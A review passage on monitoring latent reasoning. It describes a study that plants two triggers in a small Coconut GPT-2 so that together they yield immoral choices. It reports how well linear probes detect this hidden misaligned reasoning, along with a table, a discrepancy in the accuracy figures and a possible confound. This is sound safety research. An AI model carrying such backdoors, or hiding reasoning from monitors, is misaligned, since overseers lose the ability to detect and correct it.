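*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. It uses probes to find directions in the latent vectors and reports that moving the vectors along those directions improves performance without changing the model's weights. This shows that the directions affect the answer, but, as with steering in written traces, it doesn't establish that they represent what the probe's label suggests.

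### A probe for hidden misaligned reasoning

*Ulterior Motives* tested whether a monitor could detect misaligned reasoning that doesn't show in the output. It trained a 124-million-parameter Coconut version of GPT-2 on short stories about moral choices, and the training planted two triggers in the model. The first trigger made the model learn from immoral reasoning but still choose the moral action. The second had no effect alone, but together with the first it made the model choose the immoral action.

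The triggers worked as intended. The model chose the moral action more than 91 per cent of the time with no trigger or only one, and 12.4 per cent of the time with both.

For each of six latent positions, the study trained a linear probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. It then tested the probe on runs with only the first trigger and runs with neither, which almost always end in the same moral action. There were 1,000 test cases of each kind:

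| Latent position | Detected, of 1,000 with the first trigger | False alarms, of 1,000 with no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 887 | 94 |
| 2 | 839 | 92 |
| 3 | 774 | 91 |
| 4 | 702 | 90 |
| 5 | 631 | 86 |
| 6 | 563 | 83 |

The study suggests that detections declined because the model plans something immoral in its first latent steps and suppresses it later. It recommends that monitors focus on the early steps. A probe on the first vector alone was 89.4 per cent accurate, compared with 68.7 per cent for a probe on the average of all six.

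The size of the decline is uncertain. The counts for the sixth position imply an accuracy of 74.0 per cent, but the study's main results list 58.3 per cent for the same position, with no explanation for the difference. If the lower figure and the number of false alarms are both correct, the probe detected only about 249 of the 1,000 cases.

The whole pattern also has a simpler explanation. In both training and testing, the first trigger is present in one group and absent from the other, so the probe could have learned to detect traces of that unusual token in the latent vectors rather than moral reasoning. Those traces might well be strongest in the first vector, just after the prompt, and fade as the model approaches its answer. Adding a third trigger that changes neither the reasoning nor the action would test this explanation. If the probe also flagged that trigger, its success would be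 weak evidence that it detects misaligned reasoning.
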